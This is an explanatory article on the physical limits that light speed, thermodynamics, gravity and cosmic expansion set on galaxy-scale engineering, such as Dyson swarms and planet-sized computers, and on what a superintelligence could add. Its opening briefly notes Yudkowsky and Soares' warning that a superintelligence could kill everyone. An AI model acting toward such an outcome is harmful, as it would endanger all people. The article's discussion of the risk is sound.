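# Physical limits on universe-scale engineering and what a superintelligence could carry out

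## The physical limits and what a superintelligence could add

Universe-scale engineering is the study of building projects that would use the matter and energy of whole stars, galaxies or groups of galaxies. Nobody can carry out such projects today, but physicists and philosophers study them, some to work out what traces an alien civilization might leave in the sky and some to estimate how much the far future could hold. Many of the proposals assume that a mind much more capable than ours will have worked out the details. If a mind could plan anything, what would still stop it from building on the scale of galaxies?

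The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including science and social skills. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects and they do worse than one brain in many fields. The definition concerns only thought, so a system could fully meet it without owning any energy, raw material or factories.

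Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that a superintelligence could kill everyone, describe its advantages over human thinkers in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A machine mind need not sleep, it can copy itself, and the copies can share experiences. It can also think faster, because transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if matching each neural spike took a thousand transistor steps in a row, the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is an estimate of what present chips could do with the right program, and nobody has measured it in a mind.

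Intelligence cannot overcome every limit. Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent* that a superintelligence can play noughts and crosses perfectly but cannot force a win, since good play on both sides ends in a draw. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a related point in economists' terms, that extra intelligence is worth less when something else is in short supply. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reprints his example of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. For a builder of galaxies, the scarce resources are energy, matter and time.

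### Hard limits and practical limits

Exploratory engineering works out what known physics permits before anyone can build it. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* credits the name to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his designs of molecular machines. The model case predates the name. By 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, working alone in Russia, had shown that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. A review of Drexler's book at Fourmilab notes that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance. He had shown only that no physical law ruled the rocket out. The first satellite was launched 54 years later, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen.

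In *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on settling other galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) require a technique to be compatible with known physics and plausibly within reach of human scientists one day. They acknowledge that the first condition is much easier to check. A calculation can show that a machine would work if it existed, but they call estimating when, how and whether anyone could build it "a far more subtle task". To judge the second condition, they assume that people will in the long run be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can do.

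The argument depends heavily on both assumptions. The less a natural precedent resembles the proposed machine, the less it shows that the machine could be built. Armstrong and Sandberg fairly describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns, but an acorn does this in soil and rain, and their machine would have to do it on an asteroid. They concede that the setting is harsher and reply that the machine would have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. Assuming full automation comes close to assuming a superintelligence.

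A hard limit is a bound that follows from well-tested physical law and applies to any design. For example, the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a message would take at least that many years to get there. A practical limit comes from materials, design or ignorance, and better engineering can move it. Fourmilab's review gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, which nobody has built but somebody probably could with unlimited money and a few decades. Greater intelligence can push back practical limits, but it can only discover where the hard limits are.

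### Light speed

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. In Einstein's special relativity, when two events are too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which came first, and none of them is wrong. A signal between two such events would arrive before it left for some observers. With two such signals in relay, a sender could receive the answer before asking the question. The limit therefore applies to every cause and every signal. Even a push on a rigid rod travels along it only at the speed of sound. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) uses a figure of roughly 17 kilometres a second for the speed of sound in diamond. Warp drives and wormholes, the usual suggestions for evading the limit, remain speculation.

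Physicists represent the limits set by the speed of light as a pair of cones. The future light cone of an event contains every place and time that a signal from it could reach, and the past light cone contains every place and time from which a signal could have reached it (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). Even a superintelligence could act only within the future light cone of its decision and know only what lies in the past light cone.

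A signal's latency, the delay before it arrives, is at least the distance divided by the speed of light. Sandberg notes that the faster a system runs, the longer its internal delays seem to it. Sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer takes about eight and a half years, which would seem like 85,000 years to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours.

The speed of light also limits growth. Bostrom points out that a civilization spreading from one place fills a sphere whose radius grows at most in proportion to time, so its resources grow at most as the cube of time. Computing power therefore cannot keep doubling at a steady rate. Expanding the sphere's radius from 1,000 to 2,000 light-years takes at least a thousand years and multiplies its volume by eight. Computing power that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about $10^{301}$ over a thousand years.

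### The energy of moving things

A mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ carries kinetic energy

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

At half the speed of light, $\gamma$ is 1.155, so one kilogram has a kinetic energy of 0.155 $mc^2$, or 1.39 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 99 percent of light speed, $\gamma$ is 7.09 and the same kilogram has 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules, about twelve times what the classical formula $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ gives. (Armstrong and Sandberg give ten times this amount for their one-kilogram probe, but the total they calculate from it matches the smaller figure, so the exponent is a typo.) As $v$ approaches $c$, $\gamma$ grows without bound, so no amount of fuel can get a ship to light speed.

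Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light would take all of that power for 19 minutes, and accelerating it to 99 percent would take nearly 13 hours.

Because energy is conserved, the launcher has to supply all of the craft's kinetic energy, and something must remove that energy if the craft is to stop at the far end. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a launcher that turns half of its energy into motion. A perfect launcher would need half as much energy as theirs, which is the minimum for any design at a given mass and speed.

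### Waste heat and the cost of forgetting

The second law of thermodynamics prevents a civilization from using the same energy over and over, even though energy is conserved. Entropy measures the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and in a closed system the total does not fall. As energy is used, it spreads into more and more arrangements until it is heat at the temperature of its surroundings and can do no more work. Some energy can be stored for a while in a battery or carried away by a moving ship, but a machine that runs steadily must shed heat as fast as it takes in power, or it will keep getting hotter.

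In space there is no air or river to carry heat off, so the machine has to radiate it. An ideal black surface at temperature $T$ gives off

$$\sigma T^4 \ \text{watts per square metre}, \qquad \sigma = 5.67 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{W m}^{-2}\,\text{K}^{-4}.$$

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 459 watts per square metre, so a machine that uses a billion watts needs 2.2 square kilometres of radiator. Doubling the radiator's temperature cuts the area by a factor of sixteen but reduces the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. An engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases waste heat at $T_c$ can convert at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of the heat it takes in. With a source at 6,000 kelvin, that limit is 95 percent if the radiator is at 300 kelvin and 90 percent if it is at 600.

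Shape also affects cooling. A ball makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a bigger ball runs hotter. Sandberg calculates that if the material survives to 1,000 kelvin and every cubic metre gives off one watt, the ball can be at most 170 kilometres in radius. If the parts fail at 600 kelvin, the maximum drops to 22 kilometres. The radiation law in that calculation is a hard limit, but the failure temperature and the choice of a ball are practical ones. Sandberg calls a sphere the worst possible choice and suggests pumping coolant out to large separate radiators.

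Thinking makes heat as well, and here physics supplies an exact minimum. Suppose a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1 and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the cell has fallen, and the surroundings must gain at least as much. The least heat that does this is the Landauer limit,

$$E = kT \ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit, so one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The cost is proportional to temperature: at 3 kelvin, near the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, it is a hundred times lower.

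The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. Reversible computing keeps enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, so the limit doesn't apply until the computer has to erase something, as it usually does. Sandberg points out that error correction is inherently irreversible, because it maps many faulty states onto one correct state, and that a machine taking in information from an unpredictable world cannot count on being able to undo what it has learned.

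### Gravity

Gravity limits how much mass can sit in one place. In a ball of uniform density $\rho$ and radius $R$, the pressure at the centre is $\tfrac{2}{3}\pi G\rho^2R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Past some radius, this pressure exceeds what chemical bonds can withstand. Sandberg roughly estimates that solid diamond gives way at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, around 1.5 times the Earth's. The limit depends partly on design, because a ball of half the density can be twice as wide and hold four times the mass at the same central pressure.

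A further limit applies whatever the material. A non-rotating mass $M$ squeezed inside the radius $2GM/c^2$ becomes a black hole, from which nothing can escape. For the Sun that radius is 3 kilometres. It grows in proportion to the mass, whereas the radius of a ball of fixed density grows only as the cube root of the mass, so a large enough ball of any density collapses. A ball as dense as water collapses at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, well outside the orbit of Mars.

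These limits rule out very large structures only if they are compact. Parts orbiting a common centre do not press on each other. Sandberg also considers structures that spin, carry an electric charge, or are held up by streams of magnetic pellets. He sees no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced system, though he expects builders to run short of material and energy.

### Expanding space

Over the largest distances space itself is stretching. Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a rubber band: as the band stretches every mark moves away from every other, and marks twice as far apart separate twice as fast. Cosmologists track this with the scale factor $a(t)$, the size of space at time $t$ relative to its size today, so that $a$ is 1 now and was smaller in the past. Dividing the actual distance between two galaxies by $a$ gives their comoving distance, which stays nearly fixed while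 the actual distance grows. The rate of expansion $H$ depends on what space contains:

$$\frac{H^2}{H_0^2} = \Omega_r a^{-4} + \Omega_m a^{-3} + \Omega_\Lambda.$$

Here $H_0$ is the present expansion rate, and the three terms stand for radiation, matter and dark energy, which is whatever makes the expansion accelerate. Armstrong and Sandberg take the present energy density to be 27 percent matter and 73 percent dark energy, with a trace of radiation. Matter and radiation thin out as $a$ grows, so their terms shrink. In the standard model, dark energy keeps a constant density, so it eventually sets the rate alone. Expansion then becomes exponential, with distances doubling every 12 billion years on Ord's figures.

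As the universe expands, a traveller covers less comoving distance each year. Light crosses one comoving light-year per year today, but will cross half of one when the scale factor $a$ reaches 2 and a quarter when it reaches 4. These yearly distances shrink fast enough that their total is finite, so light leaving now can never travel beyond a comoving distance of about 16.5 billion light-years.

Planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies do not stretch as space expands, because gravity holds them together. Astronomers call such systems gravitationally bound. Ord compares them to a pair of weights on a rubber sheet, joined by a spring strong enough to keep them together when the sheet is pulled. The Milky Way is bound to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, including Andromeda, and to nothing beyond it. Expansion therefore sets a deadline only for projects that need something outside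 the group.

This limit has weaker evidence behind it than light speed or the second law. Ord stresses that the standard cosmological model is not settled science and that some observations cast doubt on it. If the expansion did not keep accelerating, his boundaries might not hold, and someone would have to redo the analysis. Better measurements could therefore change the estimated limit, which does not depend on engineering.

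### Who has argued from these limits

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture most of its light, and in 1979 he worked out a way life might continue forever. In 1999 Sandberg published a paper on the physical limits of very large computers. He later told the 80,000 Hours podcast about *Grand Futures*, his book in progress on the limits for a whole civilization, whose draft then ran to 1,400 pages. Bostrom estimated what humanity loses for each year it delays settling space, and Ord mapped the regions that such settlement could reach. Apart from Dyson, these writers form a small circle around Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and where Armstrong, Sandberg and Ord all worked. Anyone can check their arithmetic, but they tend to share assumptions about what future engineers will manage, and those assumptions deserve more suspicion.

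They and others have specified six projects closely enough to test: capturing the whole output of a star, building a computer as large as a planet or a star system, sending self-copying probes to other galaxies, holding a civilization together across those galaxies, moving stars closer before cosmic expansion carries them away, and waiting for a colder universe in which each computation takes less energy.

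## Capturing the whole output of a star

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that collecting the Sun's whole output would give about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth could. Launching probes to other galaxies and running a computer the size of a star system would both need a supply like this, so both depend on whether anyone could build the collectors.

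### Why a swarm and not a shell

The solid sphere that popular accounts often picture around a star would not stay centered if disturbed. Newton showed that a uniform hollow shell exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it, so a star inside exerts no net pull on the shell as a whole. If a comet nudges the shell, nothing brings it back, and it drifts until one side hits the star. McInnes (2025) found an exception in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*. When two bodies orbit each other, a rigid shell can stay in place around the smaller one for certain ratios of mass and size. This exception doesn't apply to the Sun, which outweighs every possible partner in the solar system, and McInnes does not account for the strength of materials.

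Strength is the worse problem. Lacki, an astronomer with the alien-signal search Breakthrough Listen, considers a solid structure the size of a solar system impractical because the stresses would be too great (*Ground to Dust*, 2025). In a shell that does not spin, the star's gravity pulls every part inwards, and neighbouring parts must hold each other up like the stones of a dome. A rough calculation puts the stress at $\rho GM/2R$, where $\rho$ is the density of the material, $M$ the mass of the star and $R$ the radius of the shell. For iron at Mercury's distance from the Sun, this is about 9 × 10¹² pascals, thousands of times what the best steel can bear. Making the shell thicker does not help, because its weight grows as fast as its strength.

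A Dyson swarm avoids both problems. It is a cloud of separate collectors, each in its own orbit around the star, so none has to hold up another. The lightest version that Armstrong and Sandberg consider uses large thin mirrors to focus sunlight on heat engines. A sphere at Mercury's average distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass goes into covering it, each square metre gets 3.92 kilograms, the mass of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect builders to use a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on stiffer struts, which would need much less material.

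A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would settle at about 630 kelvin if only its outer face radiated away the energy it absorbed. Since sunlight has a temperature of roughly 6,000 kelvin, the swarm's engines could convert at most just under 90 percent of that energy into work. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an efficiency of one third, which also has to account for losses in beaming the power to where the builders need it.

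### Taking Mercury apart

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the planet's binding energy. The Sun emits that much energy in 79 minutes, and the collectors are meant to catch nearly all of its light. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an estimate by Alex Knapp of Forbes, with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, that the collectors would need 174 years to recover the energy. A time that long would fit collectors that catch only about a millionth of the Sun's light.

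The harder part is getting from almost no collectors to a full set, and Armstrong and Sandberg's answer is to let the swarm pay for its own growth. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, of which one third survives collection, conversion and transmission. One tenth of what remains goes into launching material, and the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and losses. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules, so the first lifting rate is

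$$\frac{9.03\times10^{9}\ \text{W}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{10}}{9\times10^{6}\ \text{J/kg}}\approx 33\ \text{kg/s}.$$

The plan allows five years to turn raw material into collectors and place them in the right orbits. At 33 kilograms a second, that period yields 5.3 billion kilograms of material. Half of it is usable, enough for about 670 square kilometres of collector at 3.92 kilograms per square metre. This increases the power supply roughly 670-fold in one cycle. Five such cycles give around 10¹⁴ square kilometres, and the sixth passes the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ that the whole sphere requires.

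Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The hand calculation is cruder because it treats each cycle's output as a batch that starts work all at once, and it has the lifting end after about 27 years. If each kilogram instead starts collecting energy only after its own five-year delay, growth falls to about 140-fold per cycle and the job takes about 36 years. The published figure lies between the two, and the difference doesn't affect the argument.

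The five years of processing cause nearly all of the delay, and energy supply adds little. On these assumptions, a square metre of collector requires about 700 million joules and produces 3 kilowatts, so it delivers that much energy in less than three days. If processing took ten years, the 36-year version would take about 63.

### How fast industry could copy itself

Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, and the plan implies a doubling every six to nine months. Nobody has yet built a factory that makes all of its own parts from raw rock, so any estimate of how fast such a factory could double is indirect.

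Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought, a research group, starts from an earlier stage, in which AI directs people who still do the physical work. Its 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, with a twofold gain from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organisations and twofold from more people in manual jobs. After that, robots build robots, and growth is measured by how long their number takes to double. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it. The last of their three phases is atomically precise manufacturing,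 which would place each atom deliberately.

One reader, commenting on *The Industrial Explosion*, pointed out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days and suggested growing biological robots the same way to build ordinary factories and mines. Flies are good evidence that matter can copy itself in days, but poor evidence that a mine and its smelter can, because flies feed on fruit that other organisms have already made. A machine on Mercury would have to start from silicate rock and iron, without air or water, and produce its own motors, bearings and chips.

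Robot production is currently much slower. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all types, although output of humanoid robots, about 16,000 in 2025, has been doubling every six months. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Still, a machine that copies itself has to make every one of its parts, and it can copy itself only as fast as it can make the slowest one. Binder's data also come from an economy that already has mines, roads and suppliers, none of which exist on Mercury.

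These estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, which matters a great deal for the next few decades and surprisingly little for the swarm:

| Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|
| One week, the fast case that Forethought discusses | 13 months |
| One year, from Binder | 55 years |
| Three years, the present average for robots from Epoch AI | 165 years |

Even the slowest of these would finish within two centuries, provided that growth continues through all 55 doublings. Waste heat makes that doubtful.

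### The heat that stays behind

Armstrong and Sandberg propose beaming all the collected power to Mercury. They raise the problem of cooling the core during digging and suggest harvesting its heat, but they do not calculate how fast the planet could lose the heat generated by the work itself.

The estimate that follows is original arithmetic on their figures, not a published result. Suppose that the nine tenths of the energy that does not go into lifting all ends up as heat on the planet. That is nine times the binding energy, or 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. Suppose also that the builders hold the surface at 1,000 kelvin, where rock glows red but iron tools stay solid. An ideal black surface at that temperature sheds 56,700 watts per square metre, which over all of Mercury comes to 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. Getting rid of the heat then takes

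$$\frac{1.6\times10^{31}\ \text{J}}{4.2\times10^{18}\ \text{W}}\approx 3.8\times10^{12}\ \text{s}\approx 120{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

Allowing for the surface shrinking along with the planet raises this estimate to about 200,000 years. To keep to the 31-year schedule, in which nearly all of the mass leaves in the last four years, the surface would have to radiate at around 13,000 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface. Everything on it would boil away long before it reached that temperature.

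The limit also takes effect early. At 1,000 kelvin, Mercury can shed the waste heat from about 1.6 billion square kilometres of collectors, roughly three times the surface area of the Earth. Under the plan, the swarm reaches that size after about twenty years, when it is less than a ten-millionth complete. From then on, extra collectors add power that the builders cannot use on the planet, and exponential growth stops.

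*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, considers a related version of the objection in response to a suggestion that the planet itself could absorb the heat. If warming a kilogram of rock by one degree takes about 500 joules, the Sun's full output would warm all of Mercury by more than a degree every second and melt it within hours. According to the post, the receivers for the power beam would probably be the hottest equipment, and few materials both stay solid at such temperatures and work well as solar panels.

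The objection is sound, but it applies to work done on the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves describe a small present-day version in which a mine on Mercury throws material into orbit and a factory there refines it. If the large version works the same way, only the launcher's losses heat the planet, and the time depends on how efficient the launcher is:

| Where the work happens | Heat left on Mercury per joule of lift | Time to shed it at 1,000 K |
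|---|---|---|
| All processing on the planet | 9 J | 120,000 years |
| Refining in orbit, launcher 50% efficient | 1 J | 13,000 years |
| Refining in orbit, launcher 99% efficient | 0.01 J | 140 years |
| Refining in orbit, launcher 99.9% efficient | 0.001 J | 13 years |

For their own probe launcher, Armstrong and Sandberg assume 50 percent efficiency, though they cite designs for superconducting electromagnetic launchers whose efficiency in theory approaches 100 percent. At 99 percent, the cargo could carry away the waste heat, and the size of Mercury's surface would no longer matter. Lifting a kilogram takes about 5.5 million joules, averaged over the whole job, so the launcher would produce about 55,000 joules of heat, enough to warm that kilogram by about 110 degrees.

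Removing most of a planet in four years would still require launching about two trillion tonnes a second. The surface on which the mines and launchers stand would sink by about two centimetres every second. No known physical law forbids this rate, but the plan includes no machinery that could survive it, and full automation would not by itself provide such machinery.

Builders could avoid most of this by making lighter collectors. Sunlight pushes on whatever it strikes, and McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, calculates that it would push a perfect mirror weighing 1.53 grams per square metre outward as hard as the Sun's gravity pulls it inward. A full sphere of such mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of material, one five-thousandth of Mercury's mass. The dwarf planet Ceres holds about fifteen times that amount,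 and lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes roughly a seventieth of the energy needed on Mercury. But the 1.53 grams has to include the engine, wiring and steering, and Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh about 2,500 times more per square metre.

### Whether a finished swarm would last

At Mercury's distance the collectors move at about 48 kilometres a second. Lacki calculates how long a swarm survives if its orbits are random. In a swarm spread through a thick shell, a collector can expect its first collision after about

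$$t_{\text{coll}} \approx \frac{P}{2\pi F},$$

where $P$ is the time one orbit takes and $F$ is the share of the star's light that the collectors block. For Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, $P$ is 88 days and $F$ is close to 1, so the first collision comes after about two weeks.

The swarm would not survive that long, because every crash sprays out fragments that cause further crashes. In Lacki's simulations this cascade destroys the swarm in

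$$t_{\text{casc}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{coll}}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{80}\,(v/v_b)^{5/3}},$$

where $v$ is the typical collision speed and $v_b$ measures how hard the collectors are to break. He takes $v_b$ to be 0.32 kilometres a second, which allows for something rather tougher than today's satellites. At 48 kilometres a second the swarm is rubble in about six hours. His own example, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, lasts a little over two days.

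Stronger materials would extend the swarm's life by days at best. Atoms that collide hard enough lose electrons, and probably nothing held together by chemical bonds can survive such collisions. Lacki estimates that this limits $v_b$ to about 11 kilometres a second. A swarm made of a material at that limit would last twelve days.

A sensible builder would arrange the collectors in orderly rings rather than at random. Each ring needs a slightly different radius, because two circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross. Lacki suggests tilting each ring a little more than the one inside it, so that neighbours travel almost together and any contact is gentle. But even gentle bumps change orbits, and repeated ones could gradually mix up the collectors' speeds until collisions become destructive. He considers leaving wide gaps between rings to stop collisions from spreading,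 or covering the collectors in hooks so that they stick together like Velcro, though the swarm would slowly thin out as they clumped.

Rings of collectors also drift from their original orbits. Planets or companion stars can distort the rings until they cross, within some millions of years. Sunlight heats each collector unevenly, and the heat the collector radiates pushes it slightly sideways. The swarm's own gravity also disturbs the orbits. For a swarm with half the mass of Mercury, Lacki's formula gives a timescale of about three million years for this effect.

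All these times are for an untended swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg call collisions a minor difficulty, since each collector has plenty of power for small corrections, and they are probably right as long as the steering works. How long the steering could fail without causing collisions depends on how closely the rings are packed. Well-separated rings could coast for a long time. If the builders pack in so many rings that they cross, collectors on one have to pass through gaps between collectors on another, and even a brief steering failure would be dangerous. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a paper on relics that extinct civilizations might leave behind, likewise concludes that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately if left alone.

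McInnes analyses a design that does without orbits. In a Dyson bubble, the push of sunlight holds each reflector still above the star. Normally this is a poor arrangement, because light pressure and gravity weaken with distance at the same rate: a balanced reflector has no preferred position, and close to the star the balance becomes unstable. In a dense cloud, however, the inner reflectors shade the outer ones. At distance $r$ the outward acceleration becomes

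$$\frac{GM}{r^2}\left(\beta e^{-\mu r} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the ratio of light pressure to gravity in full sunlight and $\mu$ measures how quickly the cloud dims the light. A reflector that drifts outwards enters deeper shade and falls back, and one that drifts inwards gets more light, which pushes it out again. The cloud steadies itself without any steering.

This also answers one of Lacki's objections. The Sun is slowly brightening, and he estimates that this would sweep a swarm of motionless reflectors out of the solar system within about 100,000 years. In McInnes's dense cloud, the balance point moves outwards only a little. Comets could still hit the cloud, and light scattered inside it could destabilize its outer edge, though the cloud's own gravity would help hold it together. For orbiting collectors, McInnes suggests using light pressure to hold them in stacked parallel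 planes, which would reduce collisions.

His reflectors are idealised sheets. A working collector has to absorb energy as well as reflect it, and light pushes an absorbing surface only half as hard as a reflecting one. The collector also has to send power out of a deliberately dense cloud without upsetting the balance of forces.

### Hard and practical limits for a swarm

The Sun's output is a hard limit unless the builders alter the Sun. Mercury's binding energy sets a hard minimum on the energy needed to dismantle the planet, but it is too small compared with the Sun's output to matter in practice. The second law of thermodynamics limits the swarm's efficiency, and that limit depends on how far from the Sun the builders place it. At the Earth's distance, a swarm would run near 390 kelvin and could turn up to 93 percent of sunlight into work, but it would need almost seven times the area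 of a swarm at Mercury's distance. The speed at which collisions tear matter apart is also a hard limit.

The radiation law is just as firm, but the 120,000 years derived from it are a practical limit because they assume that the refining is done on Mercury. Launcher efficiency, collector weight and the doubling time of industry are also practical limits, and better engineering could change each of them by a large factor. If all of these problems can be solved, including a planet-wide excavation that nobody has designed, the work would take roughly 31 years. Even a delay of a hundred thousand years would be short compared with the roughly five billion years that the Sun has left.

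Keeping the collectors in an orbiting swarm apart is also a practical problem, but the steering has to work for as long as the swarm does, unless a cloud like McInnes's can be made from collectors that do useful work.

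## Building a thinking machine as large as a planet or a star system

One proposed use for a star's whole energy output is to run a single enormous computer. Its computing power would depend on how fast matter can change state, how much information matter can store and how much heat the computer can shed. Whether it could think as one mind would depend on how long signals took to travel between its parts.

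### How fast matter can compute

A computer works by moving from one state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly any system can do that. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, derived a bound from a system's average energy $E$, counted from the lowest energy it can have. To reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from its present one, the system needs at least

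$$t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, which suggests that a computer can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the bound to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass counts as usable energy, then $E = mc^2$ is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit is

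$$\frac{2 \times 8.99\times10^{16}}{\pi \times 1.05\times10^{-34}} \approx 5.4\times10^{50}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

Adding processors does not raise the total. If a hundred of them share the energy, each runs a hundred times slower.

To reach this speed, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd pointed out, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) restates, that quantum computers already work at the limit for the small amount of energy in their logic gates. Nearly all the rest of their energy is locked up in mass. In a machine that stays solid, each atom could hold about one bit and switch up to 10¹⁵ times a second. Sandberg notes that faster switching would involve more energy than chemical bonds can hold. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atoms, so ordinary matter could perform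 roughly 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram.

The theorem is secure, but physicists disagree about whether it limits computing. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum system that runs a calculation of any length while passing through only about three fully distinct states. The system holds many stages of the calculation at once in a quantum superposition, a blend of states, so each step changes the whole only slightly. All the steps take about as long as the minimum time for flipping a single bit. The design needs at least one extra quantum bit for every step, so longer calculations need more hardware. Jordan concludes that energy alone sets no speed limit, and that deriving one also requires assuming limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast signals travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) makes the same point.

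*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit for a one-kilogram computer about a thousandfold when many operations run in parallel, and to 10⁴² operations a second when they run one after another. For a computer built from atoms, the correction is at most a factor of ten. None of these disputes affects a machine that anyone might build, because heat would stop it long before it reached these speeds.

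### How much matter can remember

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information that any region can hold:

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $R$ is the region's radius and $E$ the energy inside it, including the energy of its mass. It comes to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram and metre of radius. Sandberg calculates that a hydrogen atom could in theory hold four million bits and a proton only 44.

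The Bekenstein bound is too loose to be the practical limit on how much information a large object can store. Under the bound, one kilogram in a litre could hold about 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd estimates that it could hold only 2 × 10³¹ even in its hottest, most disordered state. A computer with the Earth's mass and size could hold 10⁷⁵ bits under the bound, but only around 10⁵⁰ at one bit per atom.

Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound. The mass that a region can hold before it collapses is proportional to its radius, so the largest possible memory grows with the region's surface area, not its volume. Lloyd considers using a black hole as a computer. A one-kilogram black hole would store 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and perform up to 10³² operations in the about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds before it evaporated. Its user would have to read the answer from its radiation, and without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody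 knows whether that is possible even in principle.

### What a star's power can pay for

Even Lloyd's one-litre laptop has to shed the heat from correcting its errors. He calculates that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate, it would still take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts through its surface, slightly more than the Sun's output. He sees this as a clear reason to run it more slowly.

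For a computer that erases a bit at each step, the Landauer limit turns a power supply directly into a speed. With the Sun's whole output and a temperature of 300 kelvin,

$$\frac{3.8\times10^{26}\ \text{W}}{kT\ln 2} = \frac{3.8\times10^{26}}{2.9\times10^{-21}} \approx 1.3\times10^{47}\ \text{erasures per second}.$$

Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023) refines this by including the entropy of the light going in and out, which raises the figure by about a quarter. His earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also gave about 10⁴⁷.

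If every operation erased a bit, about 13,000 tonnes of solid matter running at 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram could use up this whole allowance. A builder with a star and a few planets would therefore run short of power and cooling long before running short of matter. A ball the size of the Earth with its surface at 300 kelvin can radiate only 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, which limits it to 8 × 10³⁷ erasures a second. The limit for the star is about 1.6 billion times higher.

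### Sandberg's three machines

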